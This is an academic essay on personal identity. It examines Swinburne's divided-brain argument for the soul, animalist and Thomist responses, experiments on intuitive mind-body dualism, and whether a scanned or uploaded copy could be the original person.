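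### From not knowing to something unknown

The second step is the most open to doubt. Swinburne needs both outcomes, that the patient is Alexandra and that she isn't, to be real possibilities. But we may be unable to rule out either even if only one was ever possible. Similarly, most of us don't know whether the millionth decimal digit of π is 7, but it doesn't follow that the digit could have been different from what it is.

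Schwenkler objects that someone who thinks the physical facts fix who a person is can deny this. Swinburne's reply distinguishes two kinds of word. In the early nineteenth century, people could suppose without contradiction that water was not H₂O, though it could not have been anything else. They could do so because they used the word "water" without knowing what makes something water. Swinburne thinks the word "I" is different, because each of us can recognise herself as the one having this pain or that thought, and so knows what it is to be herself. He concludes that if she can describe a future for herself without contradiction, that future is possible.

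In *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Hasker (2021) thinks that a person can know which person she is without knowing everything essential to her. Before the operation, Alexandra can conceive of her soul going to one patient while the other has a different soul. She can also conceive of her life dividing and continuing in two people, neither of whom is strictly her. These are rival accounts of what she is, and at most one describes something that could happen to her. She can therefore conceive of a future that is impossible for her, which is a serious problem for Swinburne. Knowing that I am the one with the headache tells me little about what has to last for me to exist tomorrow.

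### Whether there is anything to find out

The English philosopher Derek Parfit thought there might be nothing unknown about Alexandra's case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. We could know everything that happened and still be unable to say whether it is the same club or a new one just like it. Parfit calls such a question empty because the two answers describe the same facts in different words, and nobody takes the lack of an answer as evidence that the club has a soul.

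Swinburne agrees that if a carpenter keeps the top and one leg of a table and replaces the other three legs, it may be neither true nor false that the original table still exists. But most of us feel that our own case must be different. In a passage quoted by Skrzypek (2024) in *Reduce, Reuse, or Recycle?*, Parfit admits that we are inclined to believe the question "Am I about to die?" always has a yes-or-no answer.

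Parfit also argues that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose the surgeon had transplanted only Alexandra's left hemisphere and destroyed the right. Many people would say that she had survived in Alex's body. If the surgeon transplants the right hemisphere too, the patient in Alex's body is no worse off, and a second person also remembers Alexandra's life. Parfit asks how "a double success" could be a failure. Yet Alexandra can't be both patients, and choosing one would be arbitrary. Parfit thinks the best description is that she is neither, but that this is about as good for her as ordinary survival, because each patient has the continuity with her memories, character and intentions that she had reason to care about.

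Swinburne answers with two more stories. In one, from his book *Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2019), a mad surgeon tells Alexandra that after the operation he will kill one of the two patients, and asks her to choose which. She wants to live. If there is no truth about which patient will be her, her choice makes no difference to whether she survives. Swinburne thinks it must at least be possible that there is a truth about this, as there is when someone goes in for a heart transplant.

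Hasker calls this "persuasion, not argument", because Swinburne's opponents dispute whether there is such a truth. Swinburne accepts that he only meant to bring out how implausible their view is.

In the other story, Alex will win a million dollars after the operation, and kidnappers will torture Sandra. Swinburne uses this story to argue against philosophers who say that Alexandra will be partly identical to both Alex and Sandra. If that were true, he says, she should expect experiences that are partly pleasant and partly unpleasant. But nobody will have such mixed experiences, because Alex will be delighted, Sandra will be in agony, and neither will feel what the other feels. He concludes that the idea of being partly identical to someone makes no sense.

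This is a good objection to anyone who believes in partial identity between persons, but Parfit's view doesn't require partial identity. Hasker imagines Tubby, an intelligent creature who is going to divide in two. Neither of the resulting creatures will be Tubby, but each will carry on his life, and he isn't anxious about it. If he learned that one of them would die, he would be sorry, but he would take comfort in the other. Alexandra could think of her future in the same way. She could look forward to the lottery win and dread the torture, much as a mother can be happy for one daughter and frightened for another. Hasker is himself a dualist and doesn't endorse this view. He claims only that Swinburne can't establish that the soul exists by arguing that materialists have no acceptable account of such cases.

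Parfit also argues from a series of brains in which a surgeon has replaced 1 per cent of the neurons, then 2 per cent, and so on up to 99 per cent. If there is always a definite answer about who someone is, at some point in the series replacing a single extra neuron makes the difference between the original person and somebody else. Parfit finds this hard to believe. Swinburne replies that it is at least comprehensible, and that small causes can have large effects, as when a butterfly's wingbeat leads to a hurricane.

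He is right that a sharp boundary is coherent, but the comparison with the hurricane doesn't make it more believable. A hurricane does visible damage, whereas the people on either side of the crucial neuron could think and act the same way and differ only in who they were.

Supporters of partial identity have a boundary problem of their own. If they say that having 55 per cent of a person's brain is enough to be her, Swinburne can ask why 54 per cent isn't. If they say there is no definite answer between 45 and 55 per cent, he can ask the same question about those two figures. Parfit could reply that we choose such figures for convenience, as we do when deciding how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. This is acceptable if identity isn't what matters, but it would be strange to settle by convention whether somebody is alive.

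Swinburne says the claim that identity isn't what matters could be true even if there were always a fact about who is who. He adds that almost everyone does care whether they will still exist after an operation. Parfit would tell the dead woman's daughter, who wants to know whether the machine is her mother, that she already knows everything there is to know.

Hasker raises a further difficulty for Swinburne. Suppose Alexandra's soul goes to Sandra's body. The patient in Alex's body still seems to remember Alexandra's childhood, but she has a different soul, so that childhood isn't her own. Hasker asks why she is conscious at all, and why she has these memories rather than others. Swinburne can answer part of this, because he thinks that brain events cause events in the soul, and her half of Alexandra's brain could give another soul Alexandra's apparent memories. Two people could therefore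 have those memories equally well, though only one of them was Alexandra. Swinburne's theory thus implies that having Alexandra's memories is not enough to make someone Alexandra, but it doesn't rule out that someone who acquires them in an unusual way is her.

### The argument from losing one's body

Swinburne has a separate argument for the soul that doesn't involve dividing anyone. It adapts an argument by Descartes, who reasoned that since he could conceive of existing without a body, he was essentially a thinking thing. Swinburne thinks this shows too little. If I could exist without a body, then having a soul would be enough for me to exist, but perhaps having a body without a soul would be enough too. His own version is about someone who loses her body while she is thinking:

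1. I am a substance that is thinking now.
2. It is conceivable that my body is suddenly destroyed while I am thinking and that I go on thinking.
3. No substance can survive the destruction of all its parts at once.
4. If I had only bodily parts, destroying my body would destroy all my parts, so step 2 would not be conceivable.
5. So I must already have a part that isn't bodily, a soul, and it is the only part I need in order to exist.

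Swinburne uses "conceivable" to mean free of contradiction. He supports step 2 by pointing out that we understand people who claim to have had experiences outside their bodies, even if we don't believe them. The experiences would only have to continue for a second after the body was gone.

The usual objection is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Rostalska and Urbaniak (2013), in *Swinburne's modal argument for the existence of the soul*, discuss a form of this objection that Zimmerman, William Alston and Thomas Smythe, and Stump and Norman Kretzmann raised against an earlier version of the argument. In that version, Swinburne said that I could survive the loss of my body whatever else is true of me now, provided those other facts are compatible with my being conscious and then losing my body. His critics take "I am made entirely of matter" as one of those facts. If a wholly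 material thing can be conscious, Swinburne's premise implies that it could survive the destruction of all its matter, and Swinburne denies that it could. He can rescue the premise only by saying that no wholly material thing can be conscious, but a materialist believes that she is both wholly material and conscious.

The 2019 version has much the same problem. A woman who isn't sure whether she has a soul can picture floating above her destroyed body. But if she is made entirely of matter, this couldn't happen, so she can't know that it is possible until she knows what she is made of. The argument also works in reverse. It is conceivable that I am made entirely of matter. If I were essentially a soul, that would be impossible, so I am not essentially a soul. Both arguments begin with something easy to imagine, and they can't both be sound.

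Swinburne would reply that we know what "I" refers to, and that careful reflection shows that his premise alone is free of contradiction. Both of his arguments for the soul therefore rest on the claim that knowing who I am tells me what is possible for me. Anyone who rejects this claim, as Hasker does, has little reason to accept either argument, though that doesn't show that there are no souls.

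If the argument does work, it applies to anything that thinks, as Swinburne himself says. A copy of the dead woman that could think would then have a soul, but the argument wouldn't establish whose soul it was. Swinburne believes that two souls could have exactly the same experiences all their lives and still be different souls, so somebody else could have lived a life just like yours. Even a complete record of what a woman thought and felt, then, wouldn't distinguish her soul from every other possible soul.

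### Animals that divide

Skrzypek argues that followers of Aquinas can say what Swinburne says about division, even though they think each of us is an animal. They hold that a human animal lasts as long as the same rational soul organises its body. A beating heart and working lungs are evidence that the soul is there, but its presence is a further fact.

Animalists usually say that an animal's survival consists in the continuation of its life processes, so they have no further fact to appeal to. Skrzypek describes several cases where this causes trouble:

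- An early embryo splits into identical twins. If it was already a human organism, it isn't clear whether it has died or has become one of the twins.
- A surgeon removes a man's brain and keeps the brainstem working, while the rest of his body also stays alive. Some animalists think that a human animal could survive as a brain, but others might think that it could survive without one.
- A surgeon divides a brain, including the brainstem, and puts each half in a different body. Skrzypek supposes for the sake of argument that half a brainstem could keep an animal alive.
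- On a distant planet, human beings evolve over two million years until they reproduce by dividing, as amoebas do. Christian Munthe, a Swedish philosopher, invented this case.

In each of them, life processes that began in one animal continue along two paths. According to Skrzypek, the Thomist can say that the original person is on whichever path has her soul. Since the soul has no parts, it can't be on both. It may be on neither, in which case the original person is gone. There would always be a fact about where her soul went, though we might never find it out.

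Skrzypek admits that animalists can reply that no human organism exists until twinning is no longer possible, that a body without a working brainstem isn't a living organism, and that half a brainstem couldn't sustain a life. They can also say that a person who divided like an amoeba would cease to exist. This last reply seems reasonable, since few people think there is a hidden fact about which of two new amoebas is the old one. But unless animalists change their theory, they can't guarantee a definite answer in every case. Van Inwagen, an animalist, accepts that there may sometimes be no answer to whether an animal still exists.

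Skrzypek thinks animalists could get a definite answer by treating an animal's life as something simple that underlies its chemical processes or arises from them. But their view would then be close to hylomorphism.

One objection to the Thomist answer is that it would be arbitrary for the soul to go to one side rather than the other. Skrzypek says that the soul stays in its original body while that body produces another of its kind. This makes sense if one twin grows out of the other. It doesn't help with Alexandra, because both halves of her brain leave her body and there is no more reason to think her soul was in one half than in the other.

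Hylomorphism alone also does not establish that the soul is indivisible. Aristotle knew that when certain insects are cut in two, both halves go on living for a while, and he thought that each half then had a soul. A Thomist can answer that the human soul is different because it exists in its own right. But that answer depends on Aquinas's argument that the intellect needs no bodily organ, which is far from conclusive.

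### If the brain produces the soul

Emergent dualists such as Hasker think the brain generates the soul, so they have more reason than Swinburne to expect dividing a brain to affect the soul. In *The Emergent Self*, Hasker compares the conscious subject to the field a magnet produces. If you break a bar magnet in half, you get two magnets, each with its own field. This suggests that Alexandra's divided brain might produce two subjects. But a field is spread out in space, and it is less clear what it would mean for a subject of experience to divide.

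In his essay on Swinburne, Hasker doesn't say which outcome he thinks would occur, because he offers the story of Tubby on behalf of materialists. He does say that a soul's identity depends on its origin. A soul that emerged from a particular brain, at a particular time and in a particular way, could not have been any other soul. So if a new subject emerged in one of the patients after the operation, it would not be Alexandra, even if it had all her memories. Emergent dualism by itself seems compatible with the original soul either continuing in the other patient or ceasing to exist.

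Swinburne now agrees that the development of a fetus causes a soul to exist, but he thinks no law of nature could determine which soul it will be, so God has to choose. Hasker finds this awkward because Swinburne believes that animals have souls too. If wasps are conscious, God has to choose a soul for every wasp. On Hasker's account, God doesn't have to choose, because the soul a brain produces is the only one it could have produced in that way.

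### A hamster in two boxes

Swinburne's argument appeals to our sense that a full description of Alexandra's brain and memories would leave something about her out. Psychologists have studied how early people begin to separate minds from bodies. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom told five- and six-year-olds that a machine could duplicate a live hamster.

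Bruce Hood explains the method in a HuffPost article. The machine had two metal boxes with dials and lights. The experimenter put a toy in one box, and after a delay the children found an identical toy in the other, so they concluded that the machine made copies. The experimenter then introduced the hamster and told them three things about its body that they couldn't see: it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. The children also gave it three things to remember. It heard the child's name, saw a picture the child had drawn, and felt the child tickle it. The experimenter put the hamster in the machine, and a lookalike from the same litter appeared in the other box. The children then had to say which of the six things were true of each hamster.

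About a third of the children said the new hamster had none of the original's traits. The rest thought the machine had copied some, but they were more likely to think it had copied the marble, heart and tooth than the memories. According to Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early*, about half the children thought the hamsters would not share memories, and this rose to about 70 per cent when the original hamster had a name, Dax.

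The researchers also had the machine duplicate a digital camera, to test whether the children had simply reasoned that the new hamster wasn't there when these things happened. The children were more willing to believe that the second camera had the first one's recordings than that the second hamster had the first one's memories. So they weren't applying a general rule that a copy can't have a record of events it wasn't present for.

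Adults give similar answers. Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, asked 98 people to imagine a machine that scans a hamster and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. On a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"), participants' average answer was 5.77 when asked whether the duplicate had the original's physical properties, and 3.91 for mental properties. The midpoint, 4, meant "undecided", so on average participants were unsure whether the duplicate's mind matched the original's.

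In later studies, the gap was smaller if the machine rebuilt the animal from its original molecules. This is surprising if people believe the mind is immaterial, since the choice of molecules shouldn't then matter. They may instead have a vaguer idea that something about the original is lost in a copy made from new material.

*Are You a Closet Dualist?* (2025) describes Paul Bloom's explanation of where such beliefs come from. We have one set of expectations about objects, such as that they move only when something touches them, and another about people, such as that they act on their desires. A hand reaching for a cup of coffee is an object, but it seems to move because somebody wants coffee. We may resolve this conflict by thinking of minds as something other than physical objects.

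The hamster experiments don't test Swinburne's intuition directly. He supposes that both patients have Alexandra's memories and asks which one is Alexandra. The children doubted that the memories had been copied, and the researchers didn't ask them which hamster was the original. A child who thought the second hamster remembered everything might still have thought it was a different hamster, and nearly all materialists would agree with her.

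The experiments also can't show whether souls exist, since a belief that comes naturally to people may still be true. But if Bloom is right, we would tend to think of minds as separate from bodies whether or not they were, so our finding dualism natural would be little evidence for it. Swinburne's arguments would then need to persuade people who don't already find dualism obvious.

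## One brain scan, two copies, and the materialist accounts

Philosophers who don't believe in souls also disagree about whether a copy could be the original person. Much of the discussion starts from a story about a journey to Mars, which Parfit tells in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*. A traveller presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The recording takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a machine there builds someone exactly like him out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller pressed the button, the person on Mars wakes up and remembers pressing it.

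Parfit notes in *The unimportance of identity* that some people regard this teletransporter as just a very fast way to travel. Others think the traveller has made a terrible mistake, because the man on Mars is only a replica.

In Parfit's next version of the story, a new scanner makes the recording without destroying the traveller, who can now talk to his replica on Mars. In a passage quoted by the New Statesman, an attendant warns him that the scanner damages the heart and that he must expect to die within days. The replica tells him not to worry and says he will look after the traveller's children and write the book the traveller had planned. Parfit (1987) thinks this prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival", because he believes that identity isn't what matters. Whether the man on Mars is the traveller is a separate question.

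Suppose that technicians use scanners like these on the woman whose memories they want to copy. They could build the copy out of flesh, as in Parfit's story, or run it on a computer as an upload. Assume that the copy is a conscious person either way. The procedure could go in three ways:

- The scan destroys the woman, and the technicians make one copy.
- The scan destroys her, and they make two copies.
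- The scan leaves her alive, and they make one copy.

### Five accounts, three cases

Shoemaker and Parfit combine psychological continuity with a non-branching rule. On their account, a later person is the woman if that person, and nobody else at the same time, is psychologically continuous with her. In 1981 the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a different theory, the closest-continuer view, on which she continues as whichever later being is most closely related to her, if the relation is close enough and there is no tie.

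Animalists think she is an organism, and brain theorists think she is a brain. On the constitution view, which Baker held, an organism constitutes her the way clay constitutes a statue, but something else might constitute her later, as long as her first-person perspective continued.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that people have parts in time as well as in space. Your adolescence is a part of you, as your nose is, but it includes all of you during those years. On his view, a person is a series of such stages joined by psychological connections.

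| Account | Scan destroys her, one copy | Scan destroys her, two copies | Scan leaves her alive, one copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity with a non-branching rule | The copy is her | Neither copy is her | Neither the copy nor the person with her body is her | Continuity preserves her only if it doesn't branch |
| Closest continuer | The copy is her | Neither copy is her | The person with her body is her | Two equal copies tie, but her living body is closer to her than a copy |
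| Animalism and brain views | The copy is not her | Neither copy is her | The person with her body is her | The scan moves information, not an organism or a brain |
| Constitution view | The copy could be her | At most one copy could be her | At most one of them could be her | It depends on who has her first-person perspective |
| Temporal parts | The copy is her | Two people shared her earlier life, and each continues as one copy | Two people shared her earlier life, and one continues in her body, the other as the copy | Psychologically connected stages belong to the same person |

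Animalists and brain theorists deny that a copy is ever the woman, and they do so without mentioning souls. They accept both the impossibility claim and the insufficiency claim.

The insufficiency claim has even wider support. Anyone who accepts the non-branching rule or the closest-continuer view thinks a single copy could be her, but also that two copies could have all her memories and neither be her. So they agree that copying her memories isn't enough. Only Lewis's followers, among those in the table, can say it is enough, and to say so they have to count the people in an unusual way.

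### The difference a second copy makes

Olson thinks the case of two copies shows that a single copy wouldn't be her either. Both copies get her memories in the same way, so nothing could make one of them her and not the other. They can't both be her, so neither is. When the technicians make only one copy, they do to it only what they did to each of the two. Olson argues that if the procedure doesn't preserve her when it makes two copies, it can hardly preserve her when it makes one.

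That last step assumes that nothing outside the copy and its history affects whether the copy is her. The non-branching rule denies this. Suppose the technicians start a machine in Boston. According to the rule, whether the woman wakes up there depends on whether a colleague has started another in Tokyo, even if the machines never affect each other. Hick's replicas in India and Peru raised the same difficulty. Winning a race depends on how the other runners do, but survival doesn't seem to depend on strangers in this way.

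Olson considers the rule arbitrary. The only reason the second copy would prevent the first from being her seems to be that otherwise one thing would be two things. That is a reason to want a rule like this, but it doesn't explain how the machine in Tokyo could end her life.

The rule is even harder to believe when the scan does no harm. For all Olson knows, Martians are scanning his brain at this moment and using the information to make a copy. The rule implies that he would then cease to exist and that a new person would take over his body without noticing.

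The obvious solution is the closest-continuer view, on which the woman stays in her own body if it is still alive and becomes the copy if it isn't. Olson objects that if she can survive as a copy with none of her matter, it is unclear why matter should determine who she is when there are two candidates. A defender can reply that matter always counts in a candidate's favour but isn't essential, just as an employer may prefer an experienced applicant but still hire a beginner if nobody else applies. This removes the apparent inconsistency, but who she is still depends on whether there is another candidate.

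In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) defends Nozick's view, on which outside facts help determine who someone is. He describes the problem this view addresses as insurmountable for theories that consider only inside facts.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a harmless brain scan of a man called Dave, which leaves BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. We would naturally let BioDave keep Dave's friends and possessions, because we think he is Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why he would be Dave if the scan had destroyed BioDave.

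Chalmers thinks the best reply for someone who believes in uploading is that Dave survives as both, without being numerically identical to either. This may comfort Dave, but it means that when both exist, DigiDave is not the same person as Dave. A defender still needs something like the non-branching rule to say that DigiDave would be Dave if the other did not exist.

Embryos that split into identical twins are a real case of branching. According to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, this happens to about 1 in 200 early embryos, and neither twin is numerically identical to the embryo. If one half had died right after the split, many people would say that the embryo had survived as the other half. That judgment makes an organism's survival depend on whether it has a twin, which suggests that the non-branching rule isn't as eccentric as Olson makes it sound.

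### Two people all along

Lewis's solution is that if the technicians make two copies, there were already two people before the scan. They shared the same stages until then, as two railway lines can share a track before they diverge. The woman's daughter would have had two mothers who shared one body, though nobody could have known this until the technicians made the second copy.

Lewis hoped to show that wanting to survive is the same as wanting there to be somebody psychologically continuous with you. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) explains why Parfit disagreed. Suppose someone destroys one of the two machines. The person who continued in that machine no longer exists, but somebody in the other machine is still psychologically continuous with her life before the scan. She therefore has what Lewis says she should want, even though she has not survived. Lewis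 conceded Parfit's point.

Olson raises another problem for Lewis. Defenders of temporal parts usually hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing, such as an object consisting of Barry Manilow's nose, Plato's fourth year and Yugoslavia. On that view, one object is made up of the woman's life before the scan and the copy's life afterwards. Another is made up of her life until midnight and yours from then on, and nobody thinks that object is a person. Lewis therefore needs a reason to count the object that ends with the copy as a person.

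Olson suggests that two stages belong to the same person only if the earlier one has a selfish reason to care about the later one. He imagines that kidnappers scan his brain without harming it, make a computer copy, and let him choose whether they torture the copy or the person with his body. Even if he were completely selfish, he would much rather they tortured the copy. This suggests he wouldn't regard the copy's future as his own.

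Someone might say that he would have a selfish reason to care about the copy if it were the only one left. Olson answers that no philosopher he knows of has thought that this kind of concern depends on who else exists, but he admits that his reactions to such cases may be mistaken.

### Sending a dog by telegraph

Olson doesn't think that branching is the underlying problem with copying, because a sufficiently slow kind of uploading might avoid it. He thinks the underlying problem is that we are made of matter:

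1. Each of us is a material thing.
2. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, but not all at once.
3. Transferring information moves none of a person's matter to the copy.
4. So none of us could become a copy.

You can't send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message. At best, there would be another dog at the other end. Similarly, Olson says, you couldn't point to a computer and say that it was once a three-pound mass of soft tissue.

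The argument doesn't mention souls, but if it is sound, it establishes the impossibility claim that no copy could be the woman, even if there were only one and the scan had destroyed her. Aquinas's theory of memory and Swinburne's divided brain supported only the weaker claim that copying isn't enough.

Defenders of the constitution view reject the second step. Baker and Shoemaker both thought a person could survive without any continuity of matter. Shoemaker imagined a machine that records the states of your brain, erases them, and imposes them on the blank brain of another human body. He thought you would wake up in that body, constituted by a different organism than before. Olson replies that this does not explain how a thing made entirely of matter could move when none of its matter does. A sculptor can replace a statue's arm, so that a different lump of clay constitutes the same statue,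 but most of the old clay is still there.

Someone could also reject the first step. A wave crosses the sea without taking the water with it. If a person were like a wave, or were a pattern that different things could have, no matter would need to travel. But most materialists think a person is a material thing, and they would have to give up that view to use this reply.

### Replacing the brain slowly

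Chalmers has an argument that doesn't require us to say what a person is. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work. Let Daveₙ be the patient after *n* months. Chalmers argues:

1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ = Daveₙ.
2. So Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

If replacing 1 per cent of a brain could kill someone, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us without our knowing it. Chalmers then imagines speeding up the replacement, from years to hours and then to seconds. He finds it hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once should be different in principle. If it isn't, Dave could also survive a scan that destroyed his brain. Chalmers leans towards this conclusion but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before having such a scan, though he would happily undergo the gradual procedure.

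Weir objects that he could probably survive if a Lego brick replaced 1 per cent of his brain, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would do the work of the cells they replaced. But Weir points out that this difference helps Chalmers's argument only if doing the same work is enough to preserve the person, which is what Chalmers was trying to prove.

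Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that we survive the slow replacement of our neurons if and only if we survive a destructive scan and copy. They suppose that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and so differ mainly in distance and speed. But even in slow replacement, each artificial neuron sits tens of microns from the cell it replaces. Slow replacement is also faster than it sounds, since finishing in 100 days would require surgeons to replace 10,000 neurons a second.

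Wiley and Koene think it would be arbitrary to set a distance or speed beyond which people don't survive. They find it even harder to make sense of a gradual blend, with a patient who is, say, 30 per cent the old person and 70 per cent somebody new. They conclude that slow replacement and copying are equivalent, and that we should accept both as survival. When the original is still alive, they say one person has split into two equal descendants. As with Chalmers's reply, this can't mean that both are numerically identical to the person before the split.

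Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, thinks that we could survive slow replacement but not copying, a combination Olson doubted anyone believed. Like Van Dyke in her account of resurrection, Weber relies on immanent causation, the requirement that a thing's earlier states produce its later ones from within. When surgeons replace a few neurons, the remaining ones still contribute most to the brain's next state, and the new ones gradually become established parts of the same brain. If surgeons replace everything at once, the new parts alone produce the next state.

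Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts. A new part counts as an old one after three units of time. Suppose that someone replaces *r* parts in each unit. Once the process is under way, 3*r* of the parts are new at any moment, so the share of the next state that comes from old parts is:

*L* = (100 − 3*r*) / 100

*L* is 0.97 when *r* is 1, 0.85 when *r* is 5, and 0.70 when *r* is 10. When someone replaces all 100 parts at once, no old parts are left to produce anything, so *L* is 0.

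Speed therefore matters because it affects how much of the old brain goes into making the new one. There must still be a point at which *L* becomes too low, or a range with no definite answer. Weber accepts this, just as we accept that there is no obvious point at which a heap of sand stops being a heap. Wiley and Koene think the comparison fails. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, but Wiley and Koene deny that slow and instant replacement differ in any way that matters.

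Weber answers that we already accept the difference for ordinary things. Your car is still the same car after a garage replaces a few worn parts, but not if the mechanics throw away every part and build the same model from new ones. Weber and his opponents therefore disagree about whether people are like cars in this respect, and a materialist needs some reason to think they aren't.

Weber's reply seems to be the best of the three, but it doesn't help the technicians. On his view, a person can end up with an artificial brain if her original brain gradually becomes artificial. A copy made by transferring information alone has no such link to her, so on this question Weber agrees with Olson.

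### A machine that reads two brains

Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, gives a different argument against the view that a person can survive as a copy. He imagines a machine, the Combiner, that reads the brains of two people, A and B, one bit at a time. It destroys what it has read and writes a single new brain. Somebody sets the machine to X or Y in advance. If the two bits are the same, the machine writes that bit. If they differ, it writes A's bit on setting X and B's bit on setting Y.

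A real brain would need an enormous number of bits, but four are enough to show the problem.

| Brains | A's brain | B's brain | New brain on setting X | New brain on setting Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1011 | 1001 | 1011 | 1001 |
| Exactly alike | 1011 | 1011 | 1011 | 1011 |

When the brains differ, as they do here in the third bit, setting X produces a copy of A's brain and setting Y produces a copy of B's. A psychological-continuity theorist who thinks a person can survive by being copied should therefore say that A wakes up under setting X and B under setting Y.

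Now suppose that the brains are exactly alike, perhaps because A and B are twins who grew up on duplicate planets. The machine writes 1011 on either setting and never checks which one it is on. But on setting X the new brain still depends on A's brain and not on B's, because it would have been different if A's had been different, but not if B's had. So the theorist should still say that A wakes up on X and B on Y.

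Pruss imagines that the setting is a letter written on paper in a sealed envelope, which the machine would open only if it found a difference. It finds none, so the envelope stays shut. It seems absurd that an unopened envelope could determine who wakes up. Pruss concludes that the theory is false, though he calls the paper a draft and says he is "not entirely convinced" by its arguments.

The best reply is that when the brains are alike, the machine merges the two people. It writes each 1 because it has read a 1 in both brains, so A and B are equally continuous with the person who wakes up. The non-branching rule excludes merging as well as splitting, so neither A nor B survives, whatever the envelope contains.

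Pruss answers that helping to cause the result isn't enough. The machine could run on electricity from B's brain without making the new person continuous with B. But the electricity wouldn't affect which bits the machine wrote, whereas in this case the machine acts on what it reads in B's brain.

Another of Pruss's examples also helps the theorist. A machine scans A's brain and changes it only where it differs from B's. The two brains already match, so the machine changes nothing, and A is obviously unharmed. Yet A's brain would have ended up like B's whatever it had been like before. This suggests that we shouldn't judge whether A survives by what would have happened if A's brain had been different.

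The reply still has the strange consequence that, on setting X, A survives if B's brain differs from A's by one bit but not if the two match exactly, although the new brain is the same in both cases. Pruss finds this absurd too. But anyone who accepts the non-branching rule already believes that a person's survival can depend on a brain somewhere else, as in the Boston and Tokyo case, so they can probably accept the same about the Combiner.

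Animalists and brain theorists avoid this difficulty because they think neither A nor B survives on either setting. A dualist would say that Pruss has left out the essential fact of where the souls went.

Pruss ends with a case that doesn't need a Combiner. Two people have identical brain scans, and to save space the computer keeps only one file, with a note that there were two. If technicians later made two people from that file, it is hard to see what would make either new person one of the originals rather than the other original.

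### What philosophers say about uploading

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. One question, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the roughly 1,000 people who answered, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards "survival", and 18.4 per cent gave another answer. On the teletransporter question, which specified "new matter", 40.1 per cent chose death, 35.2 per cent survival, and 24.8 per cent something else.

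Belief in souls can't explain most of the votes for death. Only 32.1 per cent of respondents rejected physicalism about the mind, and many people who reject it don't believe in souls either. Even if everyone who rejected physicalism had answered "death", they would have been only part of the 54.2 per cent who gave that answer, although different numbers of people answered the two questions.

Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey, people's answers about the teletransporter varied with their theories of personal identity. Among those who favoured a psychological view, 67 per cent said that the traveller survives and 22 per cent that he dies. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12 per cent said that he survives and 70 per cent that he dies. Believers in a further fact were more divided, with 33 per cent for survival and 47 per cent for death.

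The question about uploading is harder to interpret. Some people may have chosen "death" because they thought the emulation would be a different person, and others because they thought it wouldn't be conscious at all. In the 2020 survey, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. The teletransporter produces a person of flesh and blood, so fewer people would doubt that he was conscious. Opinion on whether he was the traveller was also much more evenly divided than opinion on uploading.

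## Wittgenstein rebuilt from a scan, and what substance dualism rules out

Those who think a person can survive uploading usually think the procedure itself preserves her. On their view, if someone copies the right information from her brain in the right way, she wakes up in the computer. Olson has a story that makes this hard to believe even if nobody ever makes a second copy.

Suppose somebody scanned Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died in 1951, and two societies now have the scan. The British Wittgenstein Society has a long list of questions about his work. Its members expect the questioning to be traumatic and think he has suffered enough, so they want only a replica who will answer as he would have. The Austrian Wittgenstein Society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract foreign visitors.

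The Austrians want Wittgenstein back, while the British want to interrogate a replica and spare the man himself. Both need a conscious being with the mental states that Wittgenstein had in 1951, and both would get one by running the scan on a computer. If running it brings Wittgenstein back, the British will interrogate him, and if it doesn't, the Austrians will get only a replica. It is hard to say what the Austrians should do that the British should avoid. Olson concludes that if the procedure preserves the person, there is no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and making someone new who is just like him.

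The non-branching rule has the strange consequence that the British could protect Wittgenstein by running the scan on two machines, since neither copy would then be him.

A defender of psychological continuity can reply that people and replicas still differ, even though a single run of this procedure never produces a mere replica. If a programmer who had never heard of Wittgenstein happened to write a program with exactly Wittgenstein's memories, the result would be a replica, because nothing in Wittgenstein's life would have caused it. This answers the charge that the theory abolishes the difference, but it also implies that the British can't have the mere replica they want. Their wish seems modest, since a sculptor can make a new statue from measurements of an old one without bringing back the old one.

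Olson considers two other responses. If a person is a pattern, both machines contain the Wittgenstein who was born in 1889. But people change, for example when they fall asleep and wake up, and a pattern can't. If people have parts in time, two beings share each machine, one that wrote the *Tractatus* and one that began when somebody switched the machine on. Whether the society has resurrected Wittgenstein then depends only on which of them we call a person.

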